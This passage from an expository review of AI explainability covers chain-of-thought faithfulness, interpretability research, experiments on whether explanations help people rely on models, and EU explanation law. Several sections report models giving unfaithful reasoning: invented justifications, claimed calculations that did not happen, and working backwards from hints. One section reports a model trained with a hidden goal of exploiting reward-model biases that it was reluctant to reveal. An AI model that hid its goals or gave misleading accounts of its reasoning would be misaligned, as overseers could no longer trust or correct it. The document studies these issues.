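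Their definition of a faithful chain of thought requires that the steps be sound reasoning, affect the answer, and disclose all the relevant causes. The first requirement seems misplaced. A chain of thought that accurately shows a model's bad reasoning would be unfaithful by this definition, even though it gives users good reason to distrust the model.

Critics dispute the third requirement, completeness. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one, since any short text must leave out most of what a transformer computes. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful chains were faithful by other measures. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often with a larger reasoning budget. They have a fair objection to calling a chain of thought false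 because of an omission. But a person deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know if a hint changed it.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model that needs a scratchpad to do something complicated will leave traces on it, whether or not the text is an honest account of everything that happened.

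To test this, METR chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from a clue. It then added one of 131 clues. Some stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out, such as a note in a software log giving the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written steps. A model plausibly failed both to show the main steps and to mention the clue in only three of them.

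METR's standard is looser than Chen's. In METR's example, a model gets the clue "7 + 8 * 2" and writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense because it includes the steps, even though the dream story is false. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

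METR also asked another language model to read each chain of thought, without the original prompt, and decide whether the solver had used a clue. It recognised 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The detector's usefulness depends on how common clue use is. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms, so about one flag in five would be correct. A company could check those 475 flagged runs by hand much more easily than all 10,000, but it shouldn't treat a flag as proof.

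The detector did almost as well on clues that the models could use without any written steps. This is probably because the problems were too hard to solve without the clues, so a correct answer without a proper solution looked suspicious. A model that refuses a loan application because of the applicant's surname also needs no written steps, but it can usually write down a respectable reason instead. METR's results therefore support using the chain of thought to monitor for complicated misbehaviour, but they are much less useful for judging whether a decision was fair.

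The results also come from models from 2025. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its behaviour is harder for others to detect from its reasoning.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

People who don't want to rely on a model's written account can try to examine its computation. The narrower kind of "mechanistic" research takes this approach and aims for transparency in Lipton's sense, an understanding of how the model works.

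Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One of their examples, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises, is the sum 36 + 59. The model answers 95 without writing any steps. When someone asks how it got the answer, it describes the method that children learn at school:

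1. Add 6 and 9 to get 15.
2. Write down the 5 and carry the 1.
3. Add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which makes 95.

The researchers found a different process inside the model. One path estimates the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 90 and 99. The second path finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, so the sum must be 95.

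The model's explanation is correct arithmetic and a good way to teach addition, but it does not describe the computation the researchers traced. Checking the answer would not reveal the mismatch, because both methods give 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but its training gave it no such guidance on how to add without writing steps. The model gave this explanation after its answer. If it had written out the carrying first, it might well have used those steps to reach the answer.

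The same tools can test whether a chain of thought matches the model's internal computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity corresponding to the step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result. Hint tests can show that a chain of thought left something out, and internal analysis can also suggest what the model did instead.

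### What tracing misses, and how interventions check it

The difficulty in tracing a language model is that a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million "features", which are components that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. Only a few features are active at a time. The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction:

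output of the original neurons = output of the features + error

Researchers then draw a graph of how the active features affect each other and the answer, remove the parts that contribute little, and group related features by hand. Nobody can interpret the error terms. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

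Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needs several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The published cases are selected successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. So when the graph for the cosine problem shows no calculation, the calculation may be absent or the tools may have missed it.

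Because a graph describes the substitute model, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not those for naming a capital, as expected if the graph is right, and the model then named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

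A successful intervention is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram. A model that had only memorised "Dallas" with "Austin" would not be expected to answer "Sacramento" when somebody changed an intermediate step. But some interventions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the technique holds part of the network fixed, which guarantees that certain internal effects will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the final output. A successful intervention also doesn't show that the graph is complete. In the Dallas example, the model had both the two-step route and a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin.

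### Whether internal analysis can justify trust

Anthropic argues that transparency into a model's mechanisms lets people check whether the model is aligned with human values and "whether it's worthy of our trust". An explanation that only makes users comfortable would not meet this standard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an April 2025 essay that people are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand their own AI systems. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his description of this lack of understanding as "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

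The best evidence for Anthropic's position comes from cases where asking the model fails. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated systems that scored its answers during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal in conversation, but internal analysis found features connected with it. Testing the model's ordinary behaviour might also have missed the goal.

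Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott disputed the wider programme of mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that researchers are unlikely to reduce them to a list of mechanisms short enough for a person to understand. They preferred to study patterns of activity across a whole network. Later that year, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It adopted what it called a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a concrete problem and judge methods by whether they help solve it.

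Recent results show that this standard is hard to meet. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether internal analysis helps anyone predict what a model will do. The researchers began with odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In 26 of 30 attempts, for instance, Google's Gemma-3-27B said that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The misleading names of the function's inputs caused most of these errors. When the researchers changed the names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

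The researchers collected many such edits, some of which changed the behaviour and some of which didn't. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and predicted whether each edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools, including sparse autoencoders, that read the target model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from two other companies and with a second target model.

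The tools usually detected both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but they rarely showed that one caused the other. One tool describes internal activity in words, and its descriptions explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. All three tools had helped in earlier tests like the one with the hidden goal, where researchers had trained a particular fault into a model. Such faults may be easier to find than the causes of everyday mistakes.

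This is a serious negative result, especially since three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, but its scope is limited. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor intervene on the model, because it could then have found the answer by experiment, so the test excluded the kind of check that Lindsey and colleagues used for Dallas and Austin. The predictor was also a language model, and a human specialist might use the tools differently.

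The researchers had more success when they trained models on the results of such experiments to predict whether an edit would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of prompt that the training had not included. The researchers point out that these predictions have little practical value, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and observe the result. They also trained the models to give open-ended explanations, which could point to causes that nobody had thought to test, but the results were mixed.

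## Experiments on whether explanations help people trust the right outputs

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help the shop's manager, either because she doesn't read it or because it reassures her equally about right and wrong labels. To test how explanations affect people's decisions, researchers can show one group a model's outputs with explanations and another group the same outputs without them. The tests with people in the 2016 LIME paper had no such comparison group. Many later experiments have one, but they measure different things, and a high value on any of these measures can have more than one cause.

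| Measure | What researchers record | What else could produce a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Answers to a questionnaire | The explanation looks professional |
| Agreement | How often a person's final answer matches the model's | Both reached the same answer independently |
| Over-reliance | How often a person accepts a wrong output | Hardly anyone could have known the right answer |
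| Simulatability | How often a person correctly predicts the model's output | The model is usually right, and the person simply works out the right answer |
| Joint accuracy | How often the person's final answer is right | The model is accurate, and the person copies it |

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) distinguishes one-step experiments, in which people see the model's suggestion together with the task, from two-step experiments, in which they answer alone first. Only a two-step experiment shows directly whether the suggestion changed someone's mind. But answering first can itself change how people decide. In a large 2019 study by Green and Chen, answering first improved the joint performance of people and the model.

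### Accepting more advice without judging it better

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews as genuine or fake and gets 80 right. The manager accepts or rejects each label, and rejecting a label means choosing the other one. Without explanations, she accepts 70% of the right labels and 70% of the wrong ones. She therefore keeps 56 right labels and corrects 6 wrong ones, for a score of 62. With explanations she accepts 85% of both kinds. (These numbers are invented, as is the third row below.)

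| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62 |
| Explanations that persuade | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 71 |
| Explanations that help her tell right from wrong | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 88 |
| Accepting everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |

The persuasive explanations raise her score by nine points, but they don't make her better at telling right labels from wrong ones. She would have scored 80 by accepting every label without reading anything. Researchers who measured only joint accuracy would still count the explanations as a success.

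If p is the model's accuracy, r the share of right outputs she accepts and w the share of wrong outputs she accepts, then:

joint accuracy = p · r + (1 − p) · (1 − w)

Explanations may raise both r, the rate at which people accept right outputs, and w, the rate at which they accept wrong ones, by the same amount d. Joint accuracy then changes by d · (2p − 1), where p is the model's accuracy. If d = 0.15, joint accuracy rises by 0.09 when p = 0.8, stays the same when p = 0.5, and falls when p is below 0.5. The same explanations, with the same effect on people, can therefore look helpful, useless or harmful depending on how accurate a model the researchers chose.

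Right labels outnumber wrong ones four to one here, so joint accuracy exceeds 80% only if the manager is more than four times as likely to reject a wrong label as a right one. Joint accuracy can rise a long way without anyone meeting that demanding standard.

### Fake reviews and offensive tweets

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each version of the experiment had 80 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who each judged 20 reviews for five cents per review plus a two-cent bonus for each right answer. The classifier was a linear model, and the explanation shaded the ten words with the largest weights, with darker shading for larger weights.

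| What people saw with the review | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and the shaded words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (The classifier alone) | 87% |

Adding the shaded words to the label raised people's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. But their accuracy was close to chance without help, so almost anything that made them follow the classifier would have raised their scores. People who saw the shaded words followed the label 78.7% of the time. Given that figure and their accuracy, they must have accepted about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. They were only slightly better at telling right labels from wrong ones than the manager in the invented example.

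Lai and Tan also shaded words at random. People then followed the label 73.4% of the time, less than with the real weights but significantly more than with the label alone. In every version that showed a label, people followed right labels more often than wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant with the random shading and with the statement of accuracy, but not with the real weights.

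These explanations were faithful, since the shading came directly from the model's weights. But the shading did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", and few people know what a fake review looks like. Without any label, the shading improved accuracy only slightly. Some of that improvement may have come from the three practice reviews. One worker noticed that the fake practice review was full of "my" and "I" and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

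Statements about accuracy also made people follow the classifier more, even when the stated accuracy was low. People told that it was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, followed it more than people told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that this meant the classifier was correct 5 out of 10 times.

Explanations worked differently in a task people can do themselves, judging whether a tweet is offensive. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had people classify 15 tweets alone, then again with a classifier's help. Each of the 286 people in the final sample saw one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The worst was a copy of the best, trained with the labels reversed. The screen highlighted the classifier's four most influential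 words, four random words, or none. To check the highlighting, the researchers gave each classifier only the four influential words. Each classifier reproduced its original label at least 97% of the time, compared with 72–77% for random words.

Papenmeier and colleagues varied how good the classifier was, so their experiment provides some evidence about whether people's trust was warranted, and much of it seems to have been. The classifier's accuracy affected trust most, and faithful highlighting did not lead people to trust the worst classifier. With the 76% accurate classifier, only random highlighting reduced trust. With the best classifier, both random and faithful highlighting reduced it.

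Their measure of behaviour is less convincing. They counted how often people changed a right answer to match a wrong label, but the best classifier made only about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person who used it had one chance to do this. People's behaviour also didn't match their answers to the questionnaire.

### Models about as good as their users

If a model is far more accurate than the people using it, they will do better by following it more often. To rule out this effect, Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021 chose models about as accurate as their participants, who judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from the American law-school admission test. People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. But explanations did not add to that gain when people could already see the model's answer and its confidence. They made people more likely to accept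 the answer whether it was right or wrong, as in the second row of the invented example.

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used text and tabular data to test whether explanations improve simulatability, which is people's ability to predict a model's outputs. Participants did not see explanations of the inputs they were tested on, because those could have revealed the outputs. Of five methods, LIME clearly helped with tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped people predict how the output would change when the input did. There was no clear evidence that the other three helped. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them, so asking users which explanations they like is a poor substitute for testing whether the explanations help.

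The results for question answering were better. In 2021 Ana Valeria González and colleagues asked people to accept or reject answers from a system that searches a large collection of texts. Explanations taken from the passages it had found helped people choose correctly, but the best form of explanation depended on whether people read it or heard it from a voice assistant. These explanations show the evidence for the answer, unlike shaded words, which show only which parts of the input mattered to the model.

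### Language models that justify their answers

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues tested whether a language model's explanations help people check facts. They divided 80 crowd workers into groups of 16. Workers who read the model's explanation of why a claim was true or false were about as accurate as those who read passages from a search engine, and faster. But when the model was wrong, its explanation misled them. Showing workers arguments both for and against the claim reduced this over-reliance, but they were still no more accurate than those who read the search engine passages.

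Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment that separates the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving sources. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Theta was right half the time. Some answers included a paragraph of supporting detail, some included three links to sources, some included both and some included neither.

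The last column below gives the calculated scores if Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Joint accuracy (Theta 50% right) | Joint accuracy if Theta were 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
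| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Reasons made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. The increase was larger for right answers, which would mean slightly better judgement, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 on average when it was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Reasons also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For right answers, the share who wanted to ask one was 71.4% without reasons or sources and 28.2% with reasons.

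People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones even when Theta gave no reasons, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answer usually sounded more likely. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people know little about a subject and their intuition is misleading. They might resist a wrong answer more easily in a field they know.

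Providing sources led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, which is the effect explanations are supposed to have. Yet 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and had provided sources, people who opened at least one still got the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people open links. The links were all real and mostly accurate, which chatbot users can't take for granted.

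The last column shows why it is hard to recommend one design for every product. Sources alone work best with a chatbot that is right half the time, but reasons and sources together work best with one that is right 80% of the time, and there reasons alone do slightly better than sources alone. Kim and colleagues make the same point about models that are much more accurate than their users. All four scores in that column are still below the 80% that people would get by accepting every answer.

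Three of Theta's 12 paragraphs defending a wrong answer contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory reasons, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent reasons. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result suggests that reasons help people reject a wrong answer when they contain a visible mistake, but that most people still miss the mistake.

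These paragraphs gave evidence for Theta's answer, as an encyclopedia would, and none claimed to show how Theta reached it. Many people don't make that distinction. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine took at least some of its explanations as a roughly faithful account of how it worked. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

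In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people judged how likely a language model's answers were to be right. They overestimated its accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's confidence, based on its internal probabilities, people became better at judging which answers were right. This is one of the more encouraging results for text that accompanies an answer, but the improvement came from information about the model's confidence, which a number could also have conveyed.

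### An explanation with the error in plain view

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) had 218 people in Germany rate how well six job applicants suited a post in insurance and finance. They saw each applicant's CV and a percentage score that supposedly came from an algorithm. For three applicants the score was accurate, according to earlier ratings by graduate students in organisational psychology. For the other three it was 40 percentage points too low. Half the people also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as grades and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

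The researchers designed the charts so that careful readers would catch the errors. For example, one applicant deserved 60% but got 20%. Her chart showed a strongly negative effect for her final grade and a negative one for her English, although her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English.

The charts did not help people notice when percentages were inaccurate. People who saw the charts said they understood the algorithm better (3.04 on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 2.58), but their ratings stayed closer to the inaccurate percentages than the ratings of people who did not see them. The charts made little difference when the percentages were accurate. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis done after the researchers' main hypothesis about explanations had failed, so it needs to be replicated. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the key result, but the F statistic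 beside it corresponds to about 0.007, which is still significant but weaker evidence.

People partly detected the errors without help from the charts. On average, their ratings were 27 points away from the inaccurate percentages, when full correction would have taken 40. Their ratings were also 15 points away from the accurate percentages, which needed no correction. So the same people trusted the inaccurate percentages too much and the accurate ones too little.

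The charts changed the ratings of applicants but barely changed reported trust, so the researchers would have concluded from questionnaires alone that the charts had no effect on trust. In the 2003 camouflage studies, by contrast, an explanation raised both trust and reliance.

The charts may have had this effect partly because people treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that a system is competent. An experiment published by Ellen Langer and colleagues in 1978 gives some support to this idea. According to Papenmeier and colleagues, people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, and a meaningless reason worked almost as well as a good one. But when complying took more effort, people paid attention, and the quality of the reason mattered.

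### What the pooled results measure

The meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis is the broadest evidence on whether explanations are associated with trust. They found a correlation of about 0.19, which is weak on their own scale, though they call it moderate in the abstract. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

The studies' results also varied widely, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They covered different systems and different kinds of explanation, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys. The other 30 apparently used interviews or observation, although the selection rules were supposed to exclude qualitative studies. Most importantly, Atf and Lewis did not examine whether people trusted systems that deserved it,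 so an explanation that raised everyone's trust in a terrible classifier would have strengthened the correlation.

To settle whether explanations are useful, researchers need to record results for right and wrong outputs separately, as in the tables above. Many studies of trust have not done this, and pooling more studies of this kind would not answer the question.

### Answers that are easy to check

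In 2023 Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a simple theory to explain why the experiments conflict. They argued that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, whether or not it describes the model's reasoning. They added that for most decisions no explanation makes the answer easy to verify, so improvements should be rare.

The theory fits much of the evidence. A list of shaded words cannot show that a hotel review is fake, but a passage from a reliable source can show that an answer is right, and two population figures can show that an answer is wrong. If the theory is correct, faithfulness matters less for helping people use a model's answers than for auditing the model. For example, a chatbot might have found an answer in its training data and looked up a supporting source afterwards. The source would be misleading as an account of how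 the chatbot got the answer, but a reader could still use it to check the answer.

The clearest favourable results come from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues. In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI system. The researchers suspected that people over-rely on AI partly because checking takes effort, which they weigh against what they would gain. An explanation that makes the suggested route easy to follow saves a lot of work in a difficult maze, where checking a route is much quicker than finding one, but saves little in an easy maze.

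The results supported this account. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanations made checking easier, but they were less useful when they were hard to follow. People also relied less on wrong advice when a right answer earned them more money. So over-reliance is not simply a fixed weakness in how people think, and earlier experiments may have found no benefit partly because reading the explanations took as much effort as doing the task.

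A maze is an unusually favourable case, however, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall needs no further proof. Hardly any explanation of a text is as conclusive. If the shop's classifier labels a review as fake, no highlighted phrase would let the manager confirm the label, but a record showing that the customer never bought the product might. She can check a sentiment label by reading the review, so an explanation is useful only if it saves her time, and a 14-word review takes only seconds to read.

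The experiment with job applicants is harder for the cost-benefit account to explain. People could check the charts against the CVs in front of them, and the errors were large, yet people still moved towards the wrong scores. The account can explain this if comparing five bars with a CV took more effort than people thought it was worth, but the experiment did not measure effort. The result suggests that making an answer checkable is not enough if people have little reason to check.

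One response is to make people check as they go. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) broke a complicated fact-checking task into steps and had people make a decision at each step instead of only judging the final answer. This comes close to asking people to inspect a model's reasoning. It worked when people made good decisions at the intermediate steps, so they still had to judge when to rely on the model, but now at each step. Participants' reported trust in the system did not differ significantly from that of people who used other workflows.

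Products and prototypes rarely give users much opportunity to check. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) reviewed 60 papers on giving users more control over language models, 12 of which centred on explanations. Most of the designs offered only one kind of explanation, with no other kind to compare it to and no way for users to question it. They also explained one output at a time, which does little to show users what mistakes a model tends to make.

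### Small bonuses and short sessions

Most participants in these experiments risked almost nothing. A worker who misjudged a hotel review lost two cents, and Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 regardless of how many questions they got right. With so little at stake, such experiments measure agreement or confidence more than trust. Langer's requests and the maze bonuses both suggest that people pay more attention when more depends on the result. A doctor or loan officer might therefore use an explanation more carefully than a crowd worker does.

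That isn't a safe assumption, though. Professionals also have less time per case, and checking hundreds of cases a week is slow work. In the study of job applicants, about 40% of the participants said they had recruited people before, and the harmful effect of the charts did not obviously depend on whether they had. But the participants were not responsible for a real hire, as a professional would be.

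The sessions were also short, typically about 13 minutes for rating applicants and 15 minutes with Theta. People saw one prepared response per question, could not ask Theta follow-up questions, and had no chance to learn over weeks which kinds of answer tend to be wrong. Someone who uses the same classifier every day might learn to ignore its explanations or to read them well.

Mistakes were much more common in several of these experiments than they are in a good product, because researchers need wrong outputs to measure over-reliance. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, about 85% of people who ask it eight questions will get no wrong answers. Theta was wrong half the time, which gave attentive people a reason to be suspicious. A manager who has accepted 50 correct labels in a row has much less reason to read the explanation of the next one, so over-reliance on a rare mistake could be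 worse in daily use than in these experiments.

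## What laws require and what deployed systems disclose

In most of the experiments, people decided whether to accept a model's advice. When a company rejects an applicant on a model's advice, she has no such choice, and she may not care whether the model is reliable in general. She wants to know whether this decision was correct and lawful, and how to get it changed if it wasn't. Laws that require explanations mainly serve this purpose, and they also help authorities check what the company did. An explanation that exposes a mistake fulfills the law's purpose even if it makes her trust the system less.

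### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

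None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a decision. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71 of the preamble.

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) predicted that the law would "effectively create" such a right. They thought an adequate explanation must at least relate a model's inputs to its predictions, so that people can find out, for example, which features matter most and whether belonging to a minority makes someone less likely to get a loan.

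Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. A bank can describe its credit-scoring system at any time, but it can usually explain why a particular customer got a low score only after scoring her. They argued that the binding articles gave people a right only to the general description, which they called a "right to be informed". The right to have a specific decision explained appeared only in a recital, which is not binding. An earlier draft of the law had included that right, so its absence from the final articles looked intentional.

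The difference matters because a general description is the same for every rejected customer. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, agreed that no single provision creates the right, but argued that the right is not "illusory". *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) called the provisions a "strange mishmash" and warned that different countries might interpret them differently.

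### The 2025 ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

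The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case said there were clear signs that the explanation did not match the profiling that had led to her rejection. In language-model terms, the explanation was apparently unfaithful.

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so an accurate account of some other calculation was not enough. If the profiling behind the rejection differed from the calculation the company had described, the company had to explain the difference.

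The explanation must also be short and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain it. The judgment suggests it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, because explaining the inner workings of complex algorithms faces major legal and technical barriers.

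The judges based much of this on the right to contest a decision, which would be of little use to someone who could not understand the reasons for it. They also relied on recital 71, which Wachter and colleagues had pointed out was not binding.

An expert in the Austrian case had recommended giving CK the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court did not require all of this. If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority may therefore be able to check an explanation that the person cannot fully check. CK had reason to suspect hers because a good score did not fit with a refusal, but it would have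 been much harder for her to detect a false explanation that fitted the refusal.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duties between *providers*, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and *deployers*, who use them in their work. If an employer buys software to screen CVs, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

Article 13 sets out providers' obligations to deployers. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also report how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Information that helps explain individual outputs is required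 only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not oblige every provider to build in an explanation method such as LIME. It also gives rejected applicants no right to see the instructions.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also have based the decision on a system listed in Annex III, which, according to the National Law Review, covers uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. Annex III also lists critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes it.

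The Commission's first proposal for the Act contained no rights for individuals, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86, and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right covers solely automated decisions, so since the 2025 ruling, Article 86 has mattered most for decisions in which a person plays a real part.

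In July 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk duties, including Article 13, through the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For systems listed in Annex III, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the general application date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. On the face of the text, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

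Even so, Article 86 may have little effect yet, because it covers only "high-risk" systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. However, Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists CV-screening systems, so arguably the classification rules aren't needed to tell that these systems are covered.

The transitional rule in Article 111 is a more serious obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed duties begin, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts employers who use any CV screener now on sale from everything in the Act except its bans. Public authorities, and providers of systems intended for them, must comply by August 2030 regardless. The preamble discusses the exemption mostly in terms of providers' needs, so a court might read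 it more narrowly. But an applicant rejected today would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

The Omnibus also strengthened official checks. The EU's AI Office can order companies to explain the systems it supervises and give it access to them. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that handle discrimination complaints, can obtain documentation through the authorities that monitor the market.

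### Credit refusals in the United States

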